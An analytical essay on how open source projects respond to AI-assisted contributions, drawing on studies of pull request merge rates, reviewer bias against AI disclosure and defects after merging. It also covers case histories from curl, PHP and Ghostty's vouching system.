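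The median labelled pull request was small, changing two files and 37 lines. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786, and half of those they refused were closed within about six and a half hours. In a study from before AI coding tools, which Raskin and colleagues use for comparison, the median pull request also changed two files, but projects merged 85 per cent. The difference in merge rates is weak evidence about AI-assisted work in general, because maintainers generally apply the label to work they have decided to refuse.

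Only 13.9 per cent of contributors disclosed AI use when they submitted the work, and another 1.6 per cent did so after a maintainer asked. If most of the others had used AI too, disclosure rules miss most of the contributions that worry maintainers. Raskin and colleagues could not check whether they had, because the label records only what a maintainer believed. Contributors protested in 4.1 per cent of cases, which may mean that false accusations are uncommon, or that people don't bother to argue with a project that has refused their work within hours.

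### Reasons for closing a pull request

Raskin and colleagues read the discussions on 1,779 of the pull requests and recorded why maintainers had labelled or closed them, sometimes for more than one reason. The table shows the most common reasons, along with failed builds, where the project's code would no longer compile or pass its automatic checks.

| Maintainer's reason | All 76 projects | Without Transformers and Click |
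|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change makes no sense | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Change is pointless | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicates another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Fix does not solve the problem | 64 | 56 |
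| Failed build | 42 | 40 |

Maintainers mentioned a failed build or a wrong fix 106 times, but relied on the author's profile or an impression that the work looked AI-generated 199 times. A profile can arouse suspicion if, for example, the account is new and has opened several pull requests in a short time. These figures suggest that maintainers often refuse work without establishing that it is faulty.

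However, maintainers found about 680 faults in total in the changes themselves, including changes that were pointless, duplicate or untested. Some of these are matters of opinion, but they are opinions about the work. Maintainers also have no reason to keep looking for faults once they have a good reason to close a change. If a new account has sent ten similar changes that day, closing the tenth unread saves review time, and the recorded reason will be "author's profile" even if the code was also broken.

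Raskin and colleagues count 439 of 1,779 pull requests, about a quarter, that received no explanation, although they write that most received none. Most of the unexplained cases came from two projects, Transformers and Click, whose maintainers gave no reason for about 45 per cent of the pull requests they labelled, compared with about 10 per cent elsewhere. These maintainers may have been tired of explaining, or may have thought that a reply would only encourage more pull requests. A newcomer who made an honest mistake learned nothing from the refusal, and outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was fair.

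Maintainers closed 90 per cent of the labelled pull requests that were no longer open, while bots closed 5.9 per cent. Software can easily detect failed builds, missing test results and unfilled templates, so projects could automate more of these refusals.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of whether a request was merged, for both human work and work by AI agents. This could mean that insiders favour one another, or equally that experienced contributors write better code and know what the project wants.

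Reviewers describe their priorities differently from what the merge records suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents said that when judging AI-generated work from newcomers, they put more emphasis on how a contributor took part in the current review than on the reputation in the contributor's profile. They may still be sincere, because a contributor whose pull request is closed unread never gets to take part in a review.

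### Defects after merging

Merge rates and labels show what maintainers thought of a contribution, but users care whether the merged code works. Several studies have tracked AI-generated code after it was merged, and their results are mixed.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, used an AI model to check whether later pull requests corrected mistakes in earlier ones. When the model identified a correction, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. Of the merged pull requests, 3.68 per cent of those from AI agents needed a correction within 30 days, compared with 2.34 per cent of those from humans. Within the same repositories, the odds of a correction were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 per cent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

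The difference may partly reflect how people use agents. The agent that made the mistake also opened about 70 per cent of the corrections. A developer using an agent may open a separate pull request for every small mistake, while someone working without one may leave the mistake alone or correct it as part of a larger change. The study covers agents from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

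Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) reported more favourable results in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from humans, all in Python projects. The agents' pull requests were as likely as the humans' to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

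*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed changes by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 32 per cent less often than they reversed human changes in the same projects. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted AI and found no evidence of a broad decline in code quality. But AI-generated code can pass review and still have faults. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that some had introduced new problems, including a few severe bugs.

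Together, these studies suggest that merged AI-generated code from 2025 was at worst slightly more likely than human code to need fixing. A ban on AI would therefore have prevented few defects in code that maintainers were going to review anyway, so the time that review takes is a stronger argument for restrictions than the quality of merged code. But the studies left out pull requests that maintainers rejected, and the difference between AI-generated and human code might have been much larger without review.

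### The missing comparison between projects

None of these studies measures the effect of a gate, which would require comparing similar projects with and without one. The closest attempt is a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarise. Projects that adopted an explicit AI policy had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review, and their code quality also differed. However, most AI policies let anyone contribute, so the study covers written rules in general rather than restrictions on who may submit work.

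Such comparisons are also difficult because projects choose their own rules. A project may introduce a gate just after a bad month, when the next month would probably have been better anyway. Suppose a project normally receives 20 bad pull requests a month, gets 60 in May and introduces vouching in June. If the number falls back to 20, comparing the two months would suggest that vouching prevented 40 bad pull requests, although it may have prevented none. Researchers would need to compare the project with others that had an equally bad May but added no gate.

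GitHub's new settings make this more practical because they give projects a standard way to cap or close pull requests. Researchers could compare projects that turned on a cap early with similar ones that did so later, and count the defects that users reported and the time maintainers took to fix them. Counting only the code that outsiders no longer sent would be a mistake, because a project that shuts out casual contributors loses little code at first. Rahman and colleagues cite research from before generative AI in which casual contributors made up 49 per cent of contributors to popular projects but wrote only 1.7 per cent of the changes. A study that covered only 2026 would also miss any later shortage of maintainers.

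## Experiments on whether reviewers judge the work or its AI label

When a maintainer closes a pull request because it looks AI-generated, we can't tell from the record how they would have judged the same code if it had been written by hand. Researchers can test the effect of the AI label by giving people identical work, telling only some of them that the author used AI, and comparing their judgments. If the label alone counts against the author, decisions based on disclosed or suspected AI use reflect attitudes to AI as well as quality, and will keep out some work that reviewers would otherwise have accepted.

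### Identical code with and without the label

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate Python code that another engineer had supposedly written with or without AI. Those who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that the average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, a drop of 0.31 standard deviations. The average rating with the AI label was therefore lower than roughly 62 per cent of the ratings without it.

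The engineers did not clearly rate the code itself lower. Their quality ratings differed by 0.12 points between the two groups, which could easily be chance, and a true drop of more than about a third of a point is unlikely given these figures. A reviewer who thinks less of a contributor can still merge a good change, so that lower opinion could matter more when a project decides whom to admit, as with vouching.

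The penalty came from engineers who did not use the company's AI assistant themselves. They rated an author's competence 0.90 points lower when the author had used AI, while engineers who used the assistant gave no detectable penalty. The penalty was also larger for women (0.83 points) than for men (0.41 points).

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the penalty exists where almost everyone uses AI. In late 2025, the researchers gave the same four pieces of code to 447 software engineers at Microsoft, 98 per cent of whom used AI to write code. Each piece came with a randomly assigned sentence stating whether its author had used AI. The AI label lowered competence ratings by only 0.03 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06). The penalty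 Acar and colleagues found is equivalent to about 0.28 on this scale. The researchers did not ask whether participants had noticed the sentence, so some may have overlooked it. But 28 of the 238 written comments on labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on unlabelled code.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested the kind of decision maintainers make, which is whether to accept a change rather than how to rate its author. Its 385 participants each decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was harder to follow.

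In an earlier experiment, 37 students did accept fewer patches when the label named an automated repair tool as the author, though *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the association as small. The Microsoft label instead named a person who had used AI. Reviewers may be more suspicious of code if no person appears responsible for it.

An AI label can also make reviewers take longer. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as the work of an AI tool. The practitioners looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60 per cent longer for more complex passages, but their eye movements showed no sign that they read it more thoroughly. They may have spent some of the extra time on the prompt, which the label displayed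 and 14 of them used in their review. The researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found, so they cannot tell whether the extra time was useful.

| Experiment | Participants | Detectable effect of the AI label | No detectable effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | Lower ratings of the author's competence | Ratings of the code |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | None | Ratings of the author or the code |
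| *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* | 385 participants | None | Decisions to accept or refuse |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | More time looking at the code | Thoroughness |

### The author's job title

Butler and colleagues also randomly varied the author's job title between the most junior engineering grade and the senior grade of Principal Engineer. The title made more difference than the AI label. When the author had the junior title, reviewers rated the author's competence 0.18 standard deviations lower and the code itself 0.15 lower. They also found the code less readable, although they could read it themselves and the title added little information about its readability. But they did not leave more comments on the code or become less willing to recommend the author for a job.

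The effect is modest for such a large difference in rank, but it matters for gatekeeping that relies on a contributor's record. If reviewers judge code more favorably when it comes from people with standing, part of an insider's good record comes from their status. Butler and colleagues compared their result with Google's code reviews, where senior engineers get much less pushback than junior ones. They estimate that bias could account for about a third of that gap, but this is a rough estimate because it compares different measures from different companies.

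### Judgments outside programming

Experiments outside programming find larger and more consistent penalties. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to see them as less competent and motivated if they used AI at work, and they judged other AI users the same way. A poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes a hiring task in which participants had a real incentive to choose well. Those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

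Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in 2025 on whether people trust someone who discloses AI use. According to Butler and colleagues, disclosure lowered trust even when the person had used AI only for proofreading. The drop in trust was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear, so Schilke and Reimann expected it to persist as AI spread. Butler and colleagues think it may fade, because they found no such drop at Microsoft.

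The penalty seems to persist even where AI use is widespread. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that 94 per cent of American knowledge workers use AI at work. In the company's experiment with nearly 1,000 of them, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the output was identical.

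Perhaps the label matters less when people can judge the work themselves. The engineers at Microsoft were experienced reviewers reading short pieces of code. By contrast, participants in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* saw only advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Participants in *Me vs. the machine?* could read advice from ChatGPT but could not test it. They rated the same advice as lower in quality and less effective when they knew its source than when they thought another person had written it.

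The experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, an AI label will do more harm to a bug report that nobody can quickly reproduce than to a small code change with good tests.

### Before anyone reads the code

The participants in the code experiments had all agreed to review the code. A maintainer with 40 pull requests waiting, however, can use the AI label to decide which ones to open, and may close one unread over even a slight doubt. The finding that the label makes no detectable difference during a review is therefore weak evidence about whether it affects who gets a review.

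The participants also did not have to maintain the code afterwards, answer for a security hole or deal with the author again. Having so little at stake could hide a penalty for the AI label, because people find it easy to be fair when a mistake has no consequences for them, or exaggerate one, because they may rely on the label instead of thinking hard. A project could learn more by hiding AI disclosures from a random half of its reviewers and comparing which changes each group opened, which it merged and how many later needed correction.

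### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports how maintainers judged AI-written changes that were not labelled as such. Four maintainers from three open source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had actually merged. METR did not tell them which were which, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style or recognised an old change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score AI models' fixes for real problems in open source software.

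The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, all of which had previously been merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model would score 50 per cent if maintainers accepted 34 per cent of its changes. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written by the project's standards. Users could notice the first two faults, while the third mostly makes work for whoever maintains the code later. The tests had missed all three, which is good evidence that human review adds something to automated checking. But maintainers also refused nearly a third of the human-written changes, so some refusals reflect differences of opinion between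 reviewers.

The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because each had one attempt and could not respond to criticism, whereas human developers can usually revise a change after review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The study is most relevant to contributors who submit an agent's first attempt without reading it.

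Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests required a function with a particular name, although a solution could be correct without it. In its own check, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of 27 problems, which suggests that such errors were uncommon in its sample.

METR tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all of which are more than a year old. The Claude models improved over time. Many of Opus 4's changes passed tests that earlier models' changes would have failed, and fell short only on code quality, which Sonnet 4.5 then improved. A commenter in the online discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the study stopped just before a noticeable improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR has also reported rapid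 improvement in public models during 2026, so the study's figures probably overstate how often maintainers would reject the same kind of change from a current model.

In mid-2026, models still did poorly on harder tasks. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the hardest part of a new benchmark, produced changes that met maintainers' standards only 13.4 per cent of the time. The tasks and scoring differed from those in METR's study, so this result does not mean that models had got worse since then.

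### Other people's AI-generated code

Developers seem to worry less about AI-generated code when it is their own. In a survey for *From Conversation to Contribution*, their average concern was 3.9 out of 5 for other people's AI-generated code and 3.1 for their own. They also expected other people's code to need more maintenance. Only 25 people answered, or 4.2 per cent of those who received an invitation, so the exact averages mean little.

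Each developer's code is other people's code to everyone else, so developers as a whole cannot be right that other people's code is worse than their own. The respondents might still be right if they were unusually careful. They also know how thoroughly they checked their own work, which a reviewer can only guess. Some of the difference may therefore be a reasonable response to missing information, and some may be overconfidence.

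Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found similar caution, with 64.9 per cent saying they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9 per cent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4 per cent for a human one. These answers seem to conflict with the experiments that found no effect on reviewers' decisions, perhaps because the survey asked about work that AI had largely written, while the Microsoft label described a person who had used AI to help. Asking about human and AI work side by side may also have encouraged people to report a difference that would not show in their decisions.

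### The incentive to hide AI use

If disclosing AI use makes acceptance less likely, contributors have a reason not to disclose it, and the penalty falls on those who are honest about it. Suppose people send 100 AI-assisted pull requests, 60 of them carefully checked and 40 hardly checked. They disclose AI use in half of the careful submissions but only a tenth of the careless ones. The disclosed group then contains 30 careful submissions and 4 careless ones, while the undisclosed group contains 30 careful and 36 careless. A maintainer who marks down disclosed work would be penalising the group with the higher share of careful submissions.

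The real proportions are unknown, but few of the contributors whose work maintainers labelled as slop had disclosed AI use when they submitted it. One possible reason is that they feared looking incompetent. In the survey with 25 responses, 68 per cent of respondents were willing to share their conversations with an AI tool, and some of the others worried about their reputation.

Engineers at the company in Acar and colleagues' study generally did not expect using AI to lower their manager's opinion of their coding. In a separate survey there, their average agreement that it would was below 2 on a scale of 1 to 7, according to Çıtak. However, only 33 per cent of those who expected a large penalty had used the assistant, compared with 61 per cent of those who expected very little. People who disliked the tool may also have been more inclined to expect a penalty, so the fear may not explain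 the whole gap.

When contributors don't disclose AI use, maintainers have to guess. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. The developers saw only short fragments, and a maintainer who can also see the change's description and the account's recent activity may do better. Still, a maintainer who closes a change because it looks AI-generated risks rejecting handwritten work as well as good AI-assisted work.

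Still, a reviewer can reasonably use the label. In METR's study, maintainers who didn't know the source of a change refused AI changes more often than human ones. A maintainer in 2025 with time to examine only one of two changes closely would therefore have had good reason to choose the one that came straight from an agent. This justifies checking such work more closely, but not refusing it unread. Some projects ask for disclosure for this purpose. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) quotes the rules of Spec Kit, a toolkit for AI-assisted programming, according to which it is harder without disclosure "to determine how much scrutiny to apply".

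A label saying only that the author used AI does little to help reviewers decide how closely to check a change, because it covers both an agent's unread output and code that a person has tested line by line. It will become even less useful if nearly every change carries it, since reviewers may stop noticing it. Reviewers would learn more from a statement of what the contributor checked and who will answer for the change, though a careless contributor can make a false one just as easily.

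## Projects that closed their doors or required vouching

Some maintainers no longer rely on what contributors say about how they checked their work. They have stopped paying for reports, refused them all for a month, or accepted code only from people an insider has approved. Their accounts are good evidence of why they did this and how their rules work, but poor evidence of what such rules do on average, because the best-known cases come from popular projects under unusual pressure.

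### curl after the bounty

In April 2019, the curl project began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities, which it received through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for software makers. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026. He hoped to discourage worthless reports. Anyone could still report a vulnerability, so this was not strictly a gate, but it removed the reward for sending many reports in the hope that one would be valid.

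The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Only eight reports arrived in the next month, one of them valid, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 27 February 2026. Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the maintainers returned to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub did not let them publish invalid reports or label AI slop. New reports began to arrive at once. By May the project was receiving more than one a day, although it still paid nothing for them, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. The low number of reports in February was therefore probably due partly to the change of website, as Stenberg had suspected.

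The reports had also improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem. AI had helped with almost all the reports, yet between 15 and 16 per cent described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. Ending the bounty may have contributed, but people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all just ended a bounty, so better AI models are a more likely cause. However, people who had noticed no change had less reason to answer the poll.

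The reports improved, but maintainers had more work because by May reports were arriving four to five times as fast as in 2024. Suppose 100 reports in 2024 included 15 real vulnerabilities. With the same share, 450 reports would include about 68, each of which needs a fix, a test and a public notice. Maintainers would also have to rule out 382 other reports instead of 85. Better filters for slop would help little, since most of these reports are careful work.

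The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers used the time to rest and to review other people's waiting changes, but apparently gained no income. Some of them sell support, which paying customers still got during the closure. That could look like a rent, because the closure gave worried companies a reason to buy support, but no new customers signed up.

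Users bore the risk of the closure, since the maintainers would not have looked at a flaw found on 1 July until 33 days later. That is a long time for a serious flaw, but curl normally publishes a new version only every eight weeks, so many fixes reach users slowly anyway. Stenberg did not know whether attackers had gained from the closure, but said he would be surprised if they had. No backlog appeared either. In his newsletter of 8 August 2026, he counted seven reports in the first week after reopening, one of which described a real vulnerability of low severity.

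By autumn the maintainers were overloaded again. Stenberg announced that from 26 October people should report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone could help to assess and fix them. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions had been of this kind. He admitted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. Opening the review process to more people is hard to explain as an attempt to protect rents.

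The maintainers have also invited AI companies to look for flaws. In late October, curl joined a free service in which Anthropic scans important open source projects, and the first scan produced 45 reports. The maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities and classified another 36 reports as ordinary bugs. The scan therefore found real faults in 41 cases, but users were unlikely to encounter most of them. Stenberg suggested the project might reconsider taking part if later findings were as trivial.

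In September, however, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had found a high-severity flaw in curl, only the third that the project had published since 2021. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If they had grown tired of trivial reports and refused all AI-assisted ones, they would have refused this one too.

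### What PHP could have lost

PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, came closer to disaster. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the main one. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half prepared and later treat it as complete.

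A developer working for the foundation had noticed the first signs of this flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and each possible fix had drawbacks, such as forcing many add-on developers to make changes. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026 Calif, a security firm auditing PHP with the help of AI, reported a way to run code through the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and fixing it became the foundation's top priority.

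Insiders had therefore seen the fault two years earlier, but outsiders had to show them how dangerous it was. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Whittaker (2026) reported in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that mass hacks were largely averted. Attackers with similar tools might well have found the flaw, since a third team, at the security company Wiz, reported it within two weeks of the first two. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete earlier fix.

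These events are a strong argument against ignoring a security report because AI helped produce it, but a weaker one for considering reports from every stranger. Calif was working under an OpenAI programme that the foundation had joined, so the PHP team could have admitted Calif's researchers even under a strict vouching rule.

PHP takes security reports from anyone. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). If each published vulnerability came from one report, about one in eight of these reports was valid. The team uses AI to test and sort reports, but a person makes every decision. It welcomes AI-written reports as long as the sender has reproduced the fault on a copy of PHP and understands the report.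 Anyone who has found a real flaw can easily meet this requirement, but someone still has to check the reports of people who ignore it.

Refusing a security report is riskier than refusing a pull request. A project that turns down a new feature stays as it was, but an unfixed flaw can be exploited by anyone else who finds it, and users suffer most of the damage. Counting only maintainers' hours would therefore justify refusing too many reports. The number of real flaws coming to light has also risen sharply. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 checked security advisories published in GitHub's database in 2026, up to 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years.

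### Vouching at Ghostty

According to Ghostty's contributor guide, a newcomer requests a vouch by opening a discussion under the heading "Vouch Request" and briefly saying what they want to change and why. They must write this themselves, without AI. If a maintainer replies with the command "!vouch", the newcomer can send pull requests from then on.

Hashimoto wrote Vouch (2026), the software that enforces the rule, and lets other projects use it. It keeps its list in a text file with one name per line. A minus sign before a name means that the project has denounced that person. By default on GitHub, anyone with permission to sort the project's reports can vouch for or denounce people, even if they can't merge code. A project can also choose to block only denounced people, which would let in every newcomer without a bad record.

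A maintainer can read a vouch request much faster than a pull request, but the request is easy to fake, since a model can write two plausible paragraphs in an informal style. Vouching may therefore work more by giving contributors something to lose than by identifying good ones. If Ghostty only denounced people, a careless contributor could open a new account and start again the same day, but with vouching the new account needs approval too.

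A maintainer deciding on a short vouch request often won't have seen the signs of credibility that reviewers value most, because these usually appear later. When Rahman and colleagues asked what would make a newcomer's AI-assisted pull request credible, 82.4 per cent of survey respondents said that a professional response to the first feedback would be highly or extremely influential, and 81.2 per cent said the same of proper evidence of testing.

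Licensing laws usually exempt existing practitioners, but Ghostty requires people who contributed before the rule began to ask for approval like anyone else. Its maintainers, however, exempted themselves from its rules on AI use. They judged that they had earned more trust, and they may be right. In Ghostty's AI policy, they say they wrote the program with plenty of AI help and attribute the poor submissions to unqualified users of AI, not to the tools, so hostility to AI does not explain the approval rule.

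Denouncing someone is harsher than refusing to vouch for them, because bots then close everything they send to the project. This presumably includes bug reports, so a person with poor judgment about code could no longer report a real fault. The guide does not describe an appeal. Vouch has a command for removing a name, but a denounced person would have to persuade the same group of maintainers to use it.

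Hashimoto leaves such matters to each project. Willison (2026) quotes him in *Vouch* as writing, "I'm not the value police for the world." The contributor guide and Vouch's documentation clearly explain how vouching works, but they don't report how many people maintainers have refused or offer evidence that vouching has improved Ghostty, such as by reducing faults.

### What happens when projects share their lists

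Projects can also set Vouch to read one another's lists. Someone vouched for by one project could then contribute to the others without asking, and someone denounced by one could be blocked from all of them.

Sharing denouncements makes mistakes more serious. Suppose a careful programmer contributes to ten projects, and each has a one in 200 chance of wrongly denouncing them. The chance that at least one will do so is about 5 per cent. If the projects keep separate lists, the programmer usually loses access to one project. If they all block anyone whom another has denounced, the programmer loses access to all ten. Requiring denouncements from two projects would cut the risk of losing all ten to about one in 900, but only if each project judges the programmer independently instead of copying another's denouncement.

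When projects share vouches, good newcomers need approval only once, but the least careful project can admit people to all the others. Akerlof's moneylenders did well because they knew their borrowers personally, and a project does not get that kind of knowledge from a name on another project's list.

The lists are public, so people can use them in ways the maintainers did not plan. In *Show HN*, a programmer called rosslazer announced a website that collects Vouch lists from across GitHub and gives each person a reputation score. Approval from a popular project raises the score more than approval from an obscure one. The next step was to let Vouch approve contributors automatically based on the score. A maintainer who adds someone to a small project's list may then unknowingly affect whether that person can work elsewhere.

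If such scores became common, a newcomer's first vouch would matter far more than it does now. Maintainers of popular projects would also gain influence over people who had never contributed to those projects. That influence would be a rent if contributors had to compete for the maintainers' favour, even though nobody would have to pay for it.

### Code by invitation, or not at all

A few projects accept little or no outside code, however good it is. Robles and German describe five projects that restrict outside code while their own maintainers use AI agents to write code.

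| Project | Who may send code | What other people may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostty | People whom a maintainer has vouched for | Report problems, join discussions, ask for a vouch |
| Codex | People whom OpenAI invites | Report and analyse problems, explain their context |
| Ladybird | The project's maintainers | Report and test, reduce faults to small examples, discuss web standards |
| Swamp | The internal development team | Report problems, describe what they need |
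| Symfony Language Tools | The project's maintainers | Report problems and explain their context |

OpenAI used to accept outside code for Codex, with strict checks on where the code came from and who was legally responsible for it. Contributors now need an invitation, but the policy does not make clear whether an invitation covers one change or many. Swamp and Symfony Language Tools (a tool for programmers who use the Symfony web framework) ask outsiders to describe problems and leave the maintainers and their agents to solve them.

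Robles and German argue that outside code is no longer worth reviewing, no matter who wrote it. If they are right, a clear report may be more useful than a finished patch. An agent can write the patch, but the maintainer still needs to learn how people use the program and what goes wrong for them.

This explanation fits the rules in the table well, since all five projects still ask for reports. But Robles and German did not time maintainers doing both kinds of work, and even if the reason stated in a policy is good, maintainers may have acted partly for other reasons. For example, working only with colleagues is more comfortable than explaining a refusal to a stranger.

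Closing a project to outsiders has become easier since February 2026, when GitHub introduced settings for restricting pull requests. Symfony Language Tools has turned pull requests off. GitHub admits that restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning first-time contributors. It has considered a milder option that would let projects refuse any pull request not linked to a reported problem. This would keep out people who had not looked at what the project needed, but it would not satisfy maintainers who can write the fix faster themselves.

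### Stewardship communities

Robles and German call the resulting arrangement a "stewardship community". A small group decides what code goes into the program and writes it, while everyone else contributes reports, requests and discussion. They take the word "stewardship" from bodies such as conservation trusts, which look after land that other people use. A well-run trust also trains its future stewards. Robles and German fear that closed software projects will assume successors will appear without such effort.

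They predict three losses, the first of which is diversity. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, so maintainers who decide who can contribute may keep choosing people from similar backgrounds. Future maintainers come from this group, so the pattern could last. The fear is reasonable but not certain to come true, since even guilds that gave members' sons a discount often admitted many strangers. Open projects also have insiders who decide whom to promote, but outsiders there can first show what they can do.

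The second loss is that outsiders who need a neglected feature can now only ask for it, rather than contribute it. Agents could partly make up for this, because a feature that once took the maintainers a week may now take an hour. But faster coding does not make maintainers interested in a need they don't share. If a blind user asks for better screen reader support and none of the maintainers uses a screen reader, they would have to learn what good support is like before an agent could help them much.

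The third loss is successors, because someone who can never submit code has no obvious way to become a maintainer. This loss would take years to show. If a project had seven maintainers and one left every two years without a replacement, it would still have five after four years and might be working faster than ever with its agents. After eight years it would have three, and much of what the four who left knew would be gone.

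Accepting outside code does not guarantee successors either. Although curl had accepted outside changes for decades, Stenberg had made 20,000 of its 37,604 recorded changes, or 53 per cent, by January 2026, according to his *My first 20,000 curl commits* (2026). The PHP Foundation blamed its slow response partly on how few people knew the core of the language well. Accepting outside code may be necessary for finding successors, but some newcomers also have to stay for years and learn the difficult parts.

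All three losses are predictions, and these restrictions are too recent to test them. Robles and German do not recommend accepting everyone's pull requests again, since that would bring back the review work that led projects to close. A project could instead invite people who had sent excellent reports to work on the code. GitHub has suggested that it should make such contributions more visible, which would help maintainers find these people. Busy maintainers may not invite them, though, because teaching someone takes time now and benefits the project much later.

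### What maintainers owe

Maintainers can reply that nobody has a right to their free time. Ghostty's guide describes the program as a personal project that Hashimoto maintains in his spare time, and he tells the people responsible for parts of it that they have "NO OBLIGATION" to review anything. This is a good answer to a stranger who demands a review. Volunteers who feel they must answer everybody may quit, which would be worse for users than a closed project.

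The reply is weaker where a company pays the developers. OpenAI may have good reasons to accept code for Codex by invitation only, but a shortage of volunteer time is not one of them.

Some maintainers also think they owe users more than the law requires. Stenberg notes that open source projects usually give no guarantees, but he argues that pretending real vulnerabilities don't exist because AI found them would come close to betraying curl's users. He also has contracts to honour and the project's reputation to protect. His position is consistent with the July closure, since a team can take a month off and then fix what people have found. It would be much harder to reconcile with permanently closing to security reports.

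### How realistic is a fork?

The other common reply is that anyone who dislikes a project's rules may fork it, which is practical for some programs. A programmer who wants one more feature in Ghostty can add it to a private copy without persuading anyone else to use it. AI makes this easier, because an agent that can write the feature for a maintainer can often write it for the user.

Forking a security-sensitive library such as curl is much harder. Copying the code takes seconds, but the fork would lack curl's security team, whose seven members Stenberg (2026) names in a talk. The October release alone fixed 22 vulnerabilities. A fork that differed from curl by one small feature could copy each fix as it appeared. Once the code differed more, the fork's developers would have to check whether each flaw also affected their version, and sometimes write a different fix.

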